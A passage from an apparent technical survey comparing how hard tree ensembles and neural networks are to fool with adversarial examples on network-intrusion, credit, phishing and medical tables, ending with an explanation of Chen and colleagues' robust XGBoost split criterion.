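No such proof exists for the networks. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, exact verification is generally possible for tree models but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. The networks' scores are therefore only upper bounds. The white-box attack may also have been too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a sign of masked gradients, and the black-box attack SimBA did more damage to both networks than the gradient attack did. But SimBA ran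 on a smaller sample with a larger share of the families on which the networks were weakest, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Any remaining error therefore makes the networks look better than they are, yet they still did worse than the trees. At least for these models, this ranking is more reliable than the one on handwritten digits, where the same kind of error favoured the neural network and the network beat the trees. Larger networks, or networks trained against attacks, might do better.

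### Flows that could not exist

Changing features separately often produces impossible records. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration, and an attack that changes all three independently will usually break that rule. Zaro checked eight such identities and found that, on average, 74% to 93% of altered flows violated an identity that involved a changed feature, depending on the attack and the budget. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, 2021) similarly found that up to 82% of adversarial examples in network and phishing data broke the rules of the domain. Enforcing those rules raised model accuracy by up to 34%.

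In Zaro's data, enforcing the identities made almost no difference. When derived features were recomputed after every step, SimBA at a budget of 0.5 left the forest at 99.7%, XGBoost at 99.4%, the convolutional network at 20.7% and the transformer at 65.6%. None of these differs significantly from the original result, so the networks' failure doesn't depend on feature values that violate the identities.

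Zaro did not repeat the exact search with the identities enforced. Its certificates may not cover every consistent flow. For example, if an attacker doubles the bytes and halves the duration, the recomputed rate quadruples, which could take it outside the budget for that feature. A flow that satisfies the eight identities may still be impossible to produce with any sequence of packets.

The replication on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, is only partial. With three seeds and budgets up to 0.2, the forest detected 99.8% of altered flows, XGBoost 99.1% and the convolutional network 96.3%. The models rank in the same order as before, but the gap is small. Zaro reports no results for exact search or a budget of 0.5 on this dataset, so the evidence for a large gap comes from one dataset.

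### Did the frozen features protect the trees?

Zaro had not expected the trees to hold up this well and suggests, without having tested it, that many of their splits use features the attacker cannot change.

The lender's two trees show how this would work. With both features open to change, the applicant's nearest refusal is 0.05 away. If missed payments are frozen, Tree B always gives +3 and Tree A can fall no lower than −2, so the total never drops below +1 and no change in debt leads to a refusal. Freezing debt instead protects the applicant much less, because raising missed payments to 0.30 still flips the decision. The number of frozen features matters less than whether the remaining ones can still move the score enough to change the decision.

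Phishing data show the same thing on a larger scale. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost to each change to a website, with one unit for a change a phisher can make within a day and four or more for changes that take weeks, such as building up traffic. It then uses exact search to find the lowest-cost way past each detector. With all 30 features in use, the median cost was 2 for logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. Forbidding the phisher from making slow-to-change features look fully legitimate didn't help, because low-cost changes to other features were enough.

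The ban helped only after the detectors were cut down to eight features. Of these, the site's security certificate was the main one still cheap to change. Within the cost limit, 17–19% of the phishing sites then could not evade the tree ensembles, mostly sites whose certificate already looked legitimate. Every site could still evade logistic regression. Using fewer features also lowered the forest's accuracy from 95.0% to 90.0%.

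*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, 2020) showed that an attacker who could change as few as five randomly chosen features could still produce adversarial examples. An attacker who can change 42 features is therefore not obviously helpless, and the restriction alone can't explain Zaro's result. The trees must also have relied on features the attacker couldn't change, or had thresholds the attacker couldn't reach.

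Network traffic does contain enough information for the first explanation to be possible. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) trained detectors on corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data using only features that are hard for an intruder to change. A forest reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.9998, and a convolutional network 0.9996. Their features included information from destination addresses and ports, which Zaro removed, so the two feature sets differ.

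But if hard-to-change features are enough for a network as well, those features don't explain why only the trees were safe. The difference may lie in how the models use them. A tree node tests only one feature, while a network usually gives every feature some weight, so changes to the 42 features that can be altered freely can add up even when the hard-to-change ones would have been enough. elShehaby and Matrawy also tested an attack that pads real packets with random bytes. It never fooled their forest or their plain neural network, but padding UDP packets fooled their convolutional network 38.4% of the time. The plain network's result counts against a simple rule that networks spread their weight across features and trees don't.

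An ablation, an experiment that removes one suspected cause at a time, could settle the matter:

- Keep Zaro's trained trees and repeat exact search with all 82 features open to change. A collapse would mean that the frozen features had protected the trees. If detection stayed near 99%, the thresholds would simply be too far away for these budgets.
- Freeze 40 features at random, several times over. If that protects the trees equally well, the particular features Zaro froze were not special.
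- Retrain all four detectors on the 42 changeable features alone and attack them again. If the trees became as fragile as the networks, their advantage came from relying on features the attacker couldn't reach. If they stayed ahead, something else about trees would have to explain it.

Counting the splits that use frozen features would be easier but less informative, since a few splits with large scores can outweigh hundreds with small ones.

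### The units matter too

The result applies to these detectors, on this traffic, against this attacker. It doesn't show that tree ensembles are robust in general, and another study of network traffic found the reverse. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, attacked a forest that classified 99.98% of flows correctly. At a budget of 0.01, its accuracy fell to about 27%, while a neural network kept 95.5%. The inputs were designed to fool the network, so an attack aimed at the forest itself could only have done more damage.

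Their attack shifted all 30 features, including the timestamp, the port numbers and an arbitrary number identifying the flow. It also measured each shift in standard deviations of the raw values rather than their logarithms. Suppose a flow has a byte count of 99, a tree's threshold is at 999, and byte counts across the data have a standard deviation of 100,000 because a few flows are enormous. In raw units, the threshold is 0.009 standard deviations away, within even the smallest budget Raj and colleagues used. If the logged values have a standard deviation of 3.2, about the median in Zaro's data, the same threshold is 0.72 standard deviations away and out of reach at a budget of 0.5. The same forest, if it relied on this threshold, would look fragile on this flow in one study and robust in the other.

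## Credit, medical and other tabular data: what the comparisons show

Neural networks were harder to fool than trees on handwritten digits and much easier to fool in the intrusion study. Most tree ensembles, though, are used on tables of loans, payments and patients. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 attacked both kinds of model on such tables, but hardly any used equally strong attacks on both.

### What a fair comparison needs

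Unlike pixels, the columns of a table usually have different units and can't change independently. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, list four kinds of rule that an altered record must obey: some features cannot change, each feature has a range, each has a type (such as whole numbers or categories), and some features depend on others. For example, a borrower can overstate their income but cannot edit a credit bureau's file, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts.

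Data from the American lender Lending Club contain a stricter rule. The monthly instalment follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the term of t months:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% monthly interest has an instalment of $332 a month. If an attack lowers the instalment to $300 and changes nothing else, the lender's software could reject the record as inconsistent before it reaches any model.

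Categorical features cause a different problem. Models usually receive a category as several columns of zeros and ones, one column per possible value. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can change a Visa card, coded (1, 0), to (0.9, 0.1), which describes no real card. This shifts a neural network's score slightly. In a tree, it crosses a split threshold set at 1 but not one set at 0.5. Allowing impossible values can therefore favour either kind of model.

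As with network traffic, how large a change the budget allows depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose incomes run from zero to $1 million with a standard deviation of $50,000. A budget of 0.1 allows a change of $100,000 if the features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, but only $5,000 if they are measured in standard deviations. Published studies use both scales.

Simonetto's group designed an attack, called CAA, that respects all four kinds of rule. The first half follows the model's gradient and subtracts a penalty for each broken rule. For the account rule, the penalty is the number of open accounts minus the total, or zero if that is negative. The second half is a genetic algorithm, which alters records at random and keeps those that come closest to fooling the model with small, valid changes. Only the genetic algorithm works on trees, so even a study that uses CAA on every model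 may give the networks a harder test.

### Benchmarks without trees

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), the largest benchmark in this area, does not test attacks on trees. It evaluated more than 200 neural networks, of five designs, on botnet, credit, malware, phishing and intensive-care data. The paper describes these designs as roughly as accurate as XGBoost on unperturbed data.

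Their results still matter here because they show how much networks differ. On the botnet data, the five designs scored between 95.1% and 97.8% without an attack. Under CAA, two of them stayed at 95.3%, one fell to 40.8% and one fell to zero. The result of comparing trees with a neural network therefore depends heavily on which network a researcher picks. Simonetto and colleagues also found that, for ordinarily trained networks, how well a model withstood attacks that ignored the rules did not indicate how well it withstood attacks that obeyed them.

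*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 datasets and four kinds of model: logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers. All five of its attacks need gradients, so they could not have been run on trees. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, September 2026) also leaves out trees, although its own review of the field says that forests and boosted trees consistently beat traditional methods in credit scoring. It attacks logistic regression, a plain neural network and a transformer on Lending Club data.

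### Loans, phishing sites and intensive care

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison that includes trees. A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained in advance on huge numbers of synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled rows, called the context, it predicts labels for new rows without further training. Djilani and colleagues tested two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, together with a random forest, XGBoost and the five network designs from TabularBench.

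They used three of the benchmark's datasets: Lending Club loans (28 features), phishing sites (63) and intensive-care patients (186). Nobody has an obvious reason to disguise a patient's record, so the last dataset tests stability more than security. The attack budget was 0.5, which in TabularBench is an L2 distance. Their "robust accuracy" is recall, the share of positive cases, such as phishing sites, that the model still detects under attack.

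They also tried each model's altered records on all the other models. The "after" columns below give the lowest recall from either the direct attack or these transferred records, in per cent:

| Model | Loans, before | Loans, after | Phishing, before | Phishing, after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 | 6.5 | 95.9 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 11.0 |
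| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.2 | 97.4 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 77.6 | 63.6 |
| VIME | 67.1 | 2.8 | 92.5 | 47.1 | 72.3 | 50.3 |
| RLN | 68.1 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 10.6 | 77.5 | 60.9 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 5.6 | 93.6 | 8.3 | 75.5 | 46.0 |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 0.3 | 93.4 | 9.1 | 79.7 | 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 8.8 | 96.7 | 17.5 | 75.5 | 30.5 |

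Transferred records changed the results most for the forest on loans. Records altered to fool VIME, a neural network, cut the forest's recall to 6.5%, while the genetic algorithm's direct attack cut it only to 27.5%. The direct attack had missed most of the adversarial examples, and its result alone would have made the forest the second most robust model on that dataset. VIME's records also cut XGBoost's recall to 10.2%, as low as the direct attack did. Many of the same altered records therefore fool both networks and trees on loans, though transfer to trees was much weaker on phishing sites.

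The genetic algorithm would probably have found more adversarial examples elsewhere too if it had run longer. On phishing data, the recall of both foundation models fell by more than half when Djilani and colleagues raised the number of search rounds from 50 to 200. The main results use 100 rounds. This limit matters most for the trees, because no other attack targeted them directly.

The search often did a lot of damage to networks too. TabICL still detected 82.9% of phishing sites after the gradient half of the attack, but only 20.2% after the search as well. Rajhans and Khawarev tried black-box attacks only on their trees because they considered white-box attacks on a network strictly stronger. The TabICL result is a counterexample, at least for a gradient attack of ten steps.

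Djilani and colleagues, unlike Zaro, did not fix the false-alarm rate, so a model can score well by flagging more records. The forest caught only 49.3% of the positive intensive-care cases even before the attack, yet it had the highest score of all nine models on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. It evidently flags few patients, and a lower alarm threshold would have raised its recall both before and after the attack.

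The ICML reviewer suggested that trees are fragile when they use few features and might do better on a small table. The loan data has only 28 features, yet XGBoost still lost most of its recall. STG, the most robust model on all three datasets, has learned gates that switch features off, so using fewer features doesn't always make a model fragile. Perhaps it keeps features the attacker cannot change, though Djilani and colleagues did not test this.

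#### Defending a foundation model through its context

The attacker in these tests knows the foundation model's whole context. When an attacker had only a tenth of it and built examples on a copy of TabPFNv2, the real model caught 46.0% of bad loans, compared with about 9% when the attacker had the full context.

Changing the context can also defend the model. Djilani and colleagues replaced part of the context with altered rows that kept their correct labels, and repeated this over several rounds without changing the model's weights. TabPFNv2's recall under attack rose from 9.0% to 41.2% on loans and from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing, with almost no change on unaltered data. Adjusting the weights instead raised recall under attack to only 12.0% on loans and 31.2% on phishing. The researchers did not try to harden the forest or XGBoost.

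### An attack that always succeeds

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, tested an attack that uses predicted labels on XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosting library), a random forest, a single tree, logistic regression, TabPFN and the language model RoBERTa. Across five datasets, the attack succeeded on at least 95% of inputs for every model. Taken at face value, this would mean trees and networks are equally easy to fool.

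The figures cannot support that, because they omit the size of the changes. Like earlier label-only attacks, this one searches outwards until the label changes. Without a shared limit on the size of the changes, it should succeed against almost any model that ever predicts more than one class. To compare the models, we would need to know how much each record had to change.

Publishing the attack's own distances would not have fixed this, because the attack weights each feature by its SHAP value for the model under attack. The same change in income therefore counts as a larger distance for a model that relies more on income.

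Two of the datasets are also poor choices for testing adversarial attacks. One contains finished games of noughts and crosses, labelled by whether X has won, so changing one square can change the correct label. The other contains weights on a balance, where a small change can alter which way it tips. Some of the attacks counted as successful on these data may have produced correct predictions.

Kazoom's group also lists results from Agarwal and Ratha (2021), whose black-box attack on a credit-approval dataset succeeded on 32% of inputs against a decision tree and 61% against a deep network. That is a real gap, but the comparison used a single tree rather than an ensemble, and the list again gives no distances.

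### The same attack on both sides

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) come closest to a matched test in *FraudBench*. They ran Square Attack on XGBoost and a network with two hidden layers, using an L-infinity budget of 0.1 for both, with numerical features measured in standard deviations.

Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards a model for ranking fraud above ordinary records. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random one scores about the share of positive cases in the data, shown in the second column:

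| Dataset | Random ranking | Network, before | Network, after | XGBoost, before (approx.) | XGBoost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.683 | 0.651 | – | 0.774 |
| Online payments | 0.035 | 0.433 | 0.109 | 0.548 | 0.037 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.200 | 0.308 | 0.121 | 0.360 | 0.179 |
| Simulated card fraud | 0.006 | 0.626 | 0.003 | 0.678 | 0.109 |

XGBoost's "before" scores are inferred from the scores Zeng and colleagues report after discarding altered records that break the rules. For the network, these filtered scores are within 0.003 of the scores without an attack, presumably because the original record replaces each discarded one. XGBoost's filtered scores should therefore also be close to its scores without an attack.

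This also explains a reversal that Zeng and colleagues emphasise. On the online payments data, the network ranks first under the unrestricted attack, but XGBoost ranks first after filtering, mostly because it was the better model before the attack.

The unrestricted scores are mixed. XGBoost did worse than the network on online payments, where its ranking was no better than random, but better on simulated card fraud. On loans both models scored below random, which means the attack had largely reversed their rankings. A complete reversal, with every defaulter ranked below every borrower who repaid, would score about 0.11.

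The results on real card-fraud data are inconclusive. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the records and tested on a fifth of those, which leaves about ten frauds per test set. XGBoost also scored 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump has no built-in limit on how much it changes an input, so larger changes may account for part of the difference. Still, a high score under Square Attack alone is weak evidence that XGBoost is robust.

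Most of the altered records could not exist, because they broke rules that real records must follow. In the online payments data, only 22% of the records made to attack the network and 3% of those made to attack XGBoost obeyed these rules. Zeng and colleagues built an attack that repairs each record while altering it, but it relies on gradients, so they ran it only on the network.

That attack's success depended heavily on the dataset. On loans, an ordinary gradient attack left about four records that fooled the network after invalid ones were filtered out. Recomputing the instalment after each step produced 2,071. Freezing the features a borrower can't control raised this to 2,832, because frozen features cannot break any rules. The total number of changed predictions, valid or not, was almost the same with and without the freeze, so the attacker did not need to change those features. On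 online payments, the same restriction cut the number of valid successes from 94 to about 4, because the network depended on features that a fraudster could not change. Nobody has run the equivalent test on XGBoost with these data.

### When the training table changes too

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost under what they call adversarial tests. These tests change the table the models learn from, so they don't measure vulnerability to adversarial examples. One test flips the labels of the most central training rows, another adds columns of noise, and a third replaces every value with its rank in its column. XGBoost is then trained from scratch on the changed table, while TabPFN receives it as context.

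The rank test shows why such results are weak evidence about adversarial distance. TabPFNv2's accuracy fell by 8.0 percentage points on it. Ranks keep the order of the values, so XGBoost retrained on them can divide the training rows exactly as before. XGBoost would have a real advantage if a company changed how it recorded its data, but the test doesn't measure how much an applicant's record must change to alter a decision.

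### Which differences remain

None of these studies attacked trees and networks equally strongly while keeping the altered records within the data's rules. Zeng and colleagues matched the attack, but most of the records it produced were impossible. Djilani and colleagues enforced the rules but could use only half of their attack on the trees.

One difference in Djilani's results holds despite this objection. On intensive-care data, four of the five ordinary networks kept between 46% and 64% recall under the stronger attack, while XGBoost kept 35.7% under the weaker one. XGBoost caught more cases than any of these networks before the attack, so a high threshold for raising an alarm doesn't explain its result. The figure for STG, one of the four networks, is uncertain. Djilani and colleagues report 63.6%, while Simonetto and colleagues report 50.3% for what should be the same model on the same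 data, though both figures are well above XGBoost's.

On loans, XGBoost scored five to ten points higher than every ordinary network except STG. A better attack on the trees could easily remove a gap of that size, as the forest's drop from 27.5% to 6.5% shows. The phishing figures are no more reliable, because longer searches greatly lowered the foundation models' recall. Neither the forest nor XGBoost was consistently better, since the forest did far better than XGBoost on phishing but worse on the other two datasets.

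Tree ensembles look more vulnerable than linear models. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) reports a single attack on several models, none of them neural networks, across 27 tabular datasets. The attack could move a record only within a region defined by its three most similar training cases. XGBoost's average accuracy fell from 83.4% to 63.3% and LightGBM's from 83.5% to 61.9%, while logistic regression's fell from 79.5% to 68.4%. Logistic regression was therefore more accurate than both tree ensembles under attack. It had also been harder to fool than the trees on handwritten digits.

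Exact search could replace the uncertain tree figures with exact ones. The rules for the phishing and intensive-care data are linear, so a mixed-integer program could in principle include them, although 186 features and 31 rules might make it slow. The instalment formula for loans is not linear and would need an approximation. The networks' scores would still be upper bounds. But if the networks scored low and the trees had a certified high score, or the reverse with a stronger defence, we could at least rule out a weak attack on the trees as the explanation for the difference.

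## Choosing splits for the worst case: robust XGBoost

Adversarial boosting trained each new tree on altered images but kept the usual rule for choosing splits. Chen and colleagues changed that rule in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Their version of XGBoost trains without adversarial examples. It scores each candidate split by how well the split would still separate the classes if an attacker had moved the training examples.

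They introduce the idea with a picture of ten points that have two features and belong to two classes. A horizontal line, which tests the second feature, puts eight of the ten on the correct side, so ordinary training would prefer it. But all ten points lie close to the line, so an attacker who can move each point slightly can put them all on the wrong side, which lowers the accuracy from 0.8 to 0. A vertical line, which tests the first feature, gets only seven points right, but its accuracy stays at 0.7 under the same attack.

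### The ambiguity set

Suppose a node tests whether feature j is below a threshold η, and the attacker can change each feature by up to ε. Only changes to feature j affect this test, so a training example can switch sides only if its value for feature j lies between η − ε and η + ε. The examples in this range form the *ambiguity set*.

Ordinary training picks the split with the highest score S, which measures how well the split separates the classes. Robust training looks for the split whose score is highest after the attacker has done the most damage:

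best split = the j and η that maximise [ the minimum of S over all ways of moving the ambiguity set ].

With ε = 0, this is ordinary training. Chen and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and used a single ε for all of them, although the method allows a separate ε for each feature.

The minimum inside the brackets is slow to compute. Each ambiguous example can go left or right, so thirty of them can be arranged in 2^30 ways, about a billion. Chen and colleagues note that integer problems of this type are NP-hard in general, and training would have to solve one for every candidate threshold of every feature. The HIGGS particle-physics dataset has 10.5 million training examples and 28 features, so the first node alone has up to 294 million candidates. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the minimum, using one method for single trees and another for boosted trees.

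### Single trees: equal proportions

Classical decision trees often score splits by information gain, which measures, in bits, how much a split reduces uncertainty about an example's class. The gain is zero if both sides contain the same mix of classes, so the attacker wants to make the two mixes as similar as possible.

Let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of class-0 and class-1 examples at the node, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers that go left. If n₀/N₀ is smaller than n₁/N₁, moving another class-0 example to the left lowers the gain, as long as n₀/N₀ does not exceed n₁/N₁. Chen and colleagues proved this and based their approximation on it. The algorithm looks for the arrangement that brings the two proportions closest together and uses the gain of that arrangement as the robust score.

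For example, a lender's data might contain ten applicants who repaid and ten who defaulted, placed around a threshold as follows:

| Position | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Safely below | 6 | 1 |
| Just below | 2 | 0 |
| Just above | 0 | 4 |
| Safely above | 2 | 5 |

On the unaltered data, the split puts eight repayers and one defaulter below the threshold, for a gain of 0.40 bits. The attacker lowers the gain most by making all six ambiguous applicants switch sides. That leaves six of the ten repayers and five of the ten defaulters below the threshold, and the gain drops to 0.007 bits.

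Information gain depends only on how many examples of each class end up on each side, so the six ambiguous applicants have 3 × 5 = 15 arrangements that matter, instead of 2^6 = 64. The algorithm goes through the possible counts for one class and calculates the best count for the other, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the ambiguity set. The closest proportions don't always give the lowest gain. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* gives an algorithm that finds the exact worst case for a similar score, Gini impurity.

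### Boosted trees: the worst of four cases

XGBoost scores a split by how much it reduces the training loss:

S = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ) ] − γ.

G_L is the sum of the loss's first derivatives with respect to the prediction, taken over the examples on the left, and H_L is the sum of the second derivatives. G_R and H_R are the same sums for the right, and G and H for the whole node. The constant λ keeps leaf scores small, and γ is a penalty for adding a leaf. Each example has its own derivatives, so counting examples is no longer enough. Chen and colleagues compute the score for only four arrangements and take the lowest:

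- No example moves.
- The whole ambiguity set goes right.
- The whole ambiguity set goes left.
- Every ambiguous example switches sides.

This adds a small, fixed amount of work for each candidate split.

In a small example, five applicants repaid (target +1) and five defaulted (target −1). The model has no trees yet and predicts zero for everyone. If the loss is half the squared error, the first derivative is −1 for each repayer and +1 for each defaulter, and the second derivative is always 1. The first derivatives sum to zero over the whole node, so the last fraction is zero. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, a side with r repayers and s defaulters adds ½(r − s)²/(r + s + 1) to the score.

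Testing debt at 0.50 separates the two groups perfectly, but all ten applicants are within ε of the threshold. Testing missed payments at 0.20 puts four repayers and one defaulter below the threshold, and one repayer and four defaulters above it. Only two applicants are within ε of this threshold, a repayer and a defaulter who are both just below it. Each entry gives the number of repayers, then defaulters:

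| Case | Debt, left | Debt, right | Score | Missed, left | Missed, right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No move | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 4.17 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 1.50 |
| All go right | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 5 | 1.69 |
| All go left | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 1.50 |
| All switch | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 4.17 | 3, 0 | 2, 5 | 1.69 |
| Lowest | | | 0 | | | 1.50 |

Ordinary training picks debt, with a score of 4.17 against 1.50. Robust training picks missed payments, with 1.50 against 0.

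However, the true worst case for missed payments is lower than 1.50. If the attacker moves only the ambiguous repayer, three repayers and one defaulter are below the threshold, two repayers and four defaulters are above it, and the score is 0.69. None of the four cases covers this move. The attacker could carry out any of the four, so the lowest of their scores can never be below the true minimum, but it can be well above it, and a split can then look safer than it is. Here the choice stays the same because 0.69 is still greater than zero, but at a node with many candidates of similar quality, the error could change which split is chosen.

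### Gains in distance, losses in accuracy

Chen and colleagues trained a natural and a robust ensemble on each of eleven datasets, with the same number of trees in both. They measured the average L-infinity distance with Cheng's label-only attack, which gives upper bounds, and ran exact search on five of the two-class tasks. In their verification paper of the same year, Chen and colleagues ran exact search on models with the same settings for five more datasets. The table combines the two papers:

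| Dataset | Training ε | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, robust | Attack distance, natural | Attack distance, robust | Exact distance, natural | Exact distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–9 (MNIST) | 0.3 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 | 0.011 | 0.264 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0.049 | 0.156 | 0.014 | 0.091 |
| 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.168 | 0.406 | 0.064 | 0.315 |
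| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.215 | 0.411 | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.060 | 0.139 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Web spam | 0.05 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.00076 | 0.015 |
| Motor faults (Sensorless) | 0.05 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 0.023 | 0.035 | – | – |
| Competition data (ijcnn1) | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.047 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Forest cover (covtype) | 0.2 | 87.7% | 84.7% | 0.061 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
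| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.05 | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.0028 | 0.0084 |
| RNA (cod-rna) | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.034 | 0.054 |

The method worked best on the digits. Accuracy on all ten digits stayed at 98.0% while the attack distance rose fivefold. The exact distance rose by a factor of 24, because the attack again overstated the distance more for the natural model than for the robust one. Some of the changes needed to fool the robust model are large enough to be meaningful to a person. Chen and colleagues give an example in which both models are made to misclassify a "2" as an 8. A change of 0.069, which looks like faint noise, is enough to fool the natural model. Fooling the robust model takes a change of 0.344, which leaves a faint 8 visible in the image.

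The robust "2" against "6" model also improved in norms it was not trained for. Its average exact distance rose from 0.721 to 1.843 in L1 and from 0.182 to 0.781 in L2, whereas adversarial boosting had made the model easier to fool in both. The method also works on random forests. On the same task, a forest's exact L-infinity distance rose from 0.121 to 0.341, and its accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.6%.

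Robust training helped much less on HIGGS and cod-rna. The HIGGS model's exact distance tripled, but only to 0.0084, and its accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points. The cod-rna model's distance increased by 0.02, while its accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

The earlier paper's small gain of 0.006 on ijcnn1 is doubtful. In later exact searches, Zhang and colleagues found an average distance of 0.031 for a natural model and only 0.022 for a robust one, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because they used more test inputs for the robust model. Their averages for other robust models, 0.270 for the ten digits and 0.009 for HIGGS, agree with the table and are each based on at least 500 inputs instead of 50.

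### Why the cost varies

On the three image tasks, the average exact distance was between 88% and 105% of the ε used in training, and accuracy hardly changed. The distance was only 17% of ε on HIGGS, 23% on forest cover, 27% on cod-rna, 30% on web spam and 37% on ijcnn1, and accuracy fell on all five of these datasets.

A robust threshold needs a gap in the data, with few examples within ε on either side. Digit images have many such gaps because most pixels are fully black or white. With ε = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the ambiguity set contains only images in which that pixel is between 0.2 and 0.8. On cod-rna, with ε = 0.2, the ambiguity set covers up to two-fifths of a feature's range. If most examples fall in that interval, the attacker can mix the classes almost freely, and the split scores near zero however well it separates the unaltered data, which leaves only poor splits to choose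 from during training.

Part of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from setting the perturbation budget too high. Andriushchenko and Hein cut the budget for cod-rna from 0.2 to 0.025, and for diabetes from 0.2 to 0.05, so that robust models could stay about as accurate as natural ones. But even with the smaller budget, Chen's method misclassified 10.2% of the unaltered cod-rna examples, compared with 3.4% for natural trees. Its robust error was lower, at 24.2% compared with 37.6%. Much of the useful information in these data seems to lie in differences smaller than the budget, which a robust model has to ignore.

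Comparing ensembles with equal numbers of trees can exaggerate how much accuracy robust training loses. A robust forest-cover ensemble of 200 trees reached 89.4% accuracy with an attack distance of 0.073, while a natural ensemble of 100 trees reached 89.1% with a distance of 0.060. At nearly equal accuracy, the robust model was still somewhat harder to fool. Adding trees reduces robustness somewhat, though. As the robust cod-rna ensemble grew from 20 to 200 trees, its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 92.5%, but its attack distance fell from 0.077 to 0.058, not far above the natural model's 0.052. On HIGGS, even a robust ensemble of 500 trees reached only 71.8% accuracy, well below the 76.0% of a natural ensemble of 300.

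### Deeper trees and lucky test sets

Three of the robust ensembles had deeper trees than their natural counterparts: six levels instead of four for "2" against "6", eight instead of six for breast cancer, and five instead of four for cod-rna. Chen and colleagues needed the extra depth to keep accuracy comparable, and point out that neural networks also need more capacity when they train on adversarial examples. Robust trees probably need more depth because, where a natural tree can separate two groups of examples with one threshold in the narrow gap between them, a robust tree has to avoid that threshold and combine several weaker tests, which takes a longer path. Going from four levels to six raises the maximum number of leaves from 16 to 64.

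The extra depth itself probably doesn't make the models robust. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) reports that ordinary boosted models with shallow trees tended to be more robust than deeper ones of similar accuracy. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, deeper ordinary forests also tended to be easier to fool on the larger datasets. Chen and colleagues tried shallower trees as a defence on MNIST, but natural ensembles remained much easier to fool than robust ones at every depth they tested, and small ensembles lost a lot of accuracy when their trees were shallow.

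On some small datasets, robust training seemed to improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a threshold with few examples nearby is also less sensitive to random noise in the training data. Second, the robust score is never higher than the ordinary one, so robust training makes splits more cautiously, which acts as regularisation. On artificial data with two features, the robust trees drew simpler boundaries.

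The test sets are too small to support either reason, though both are plausible. The largest gain was for single trees on ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, where accuracy rose from 92.9% to 98.6%, a difference of four examples out of 70. The robust boosted models classified two more examples correctly than the natural ones on breast cancer, and two more on diabetes. On diabetes, a single robust tree got nine more of the 154 test examples wrong than a single natural tree.

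### No guarantee for the finished model

Andriushchenko and Hein observe that Chen's approximation comes "without any guarantees". The robust MNIST model, trained with ε = 0.3, had an average attack distance of 0.373, yet in their exact tests its robust error was 31.2% within a budget of 0.3. The Fashion-MNIST model had a robust error of 65.1% at 0.1, the budget it was trained for.

They also compared Chen's method with natural training on eight two-class tasks. It reduced robust error on seven of them, with one of the largest drops on "2" against "6", from 89.6% to 6.9%. On the eighth, telling a 100 km/h sign from a roadworks sign, robust error rose from 6.0% to 9.7%, so robust splitting can leave a model easier to fool than natural training does.

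The four-case shortcut may be partly responsible, but even an exact minimum would cover only one split at a time. Chen and colleagues changed only how XGBoost scores splits. The score's derivatives still come from the current ensemble's output on the unaltered example, as if an attacker could affect the new split but none of the earlier trees.

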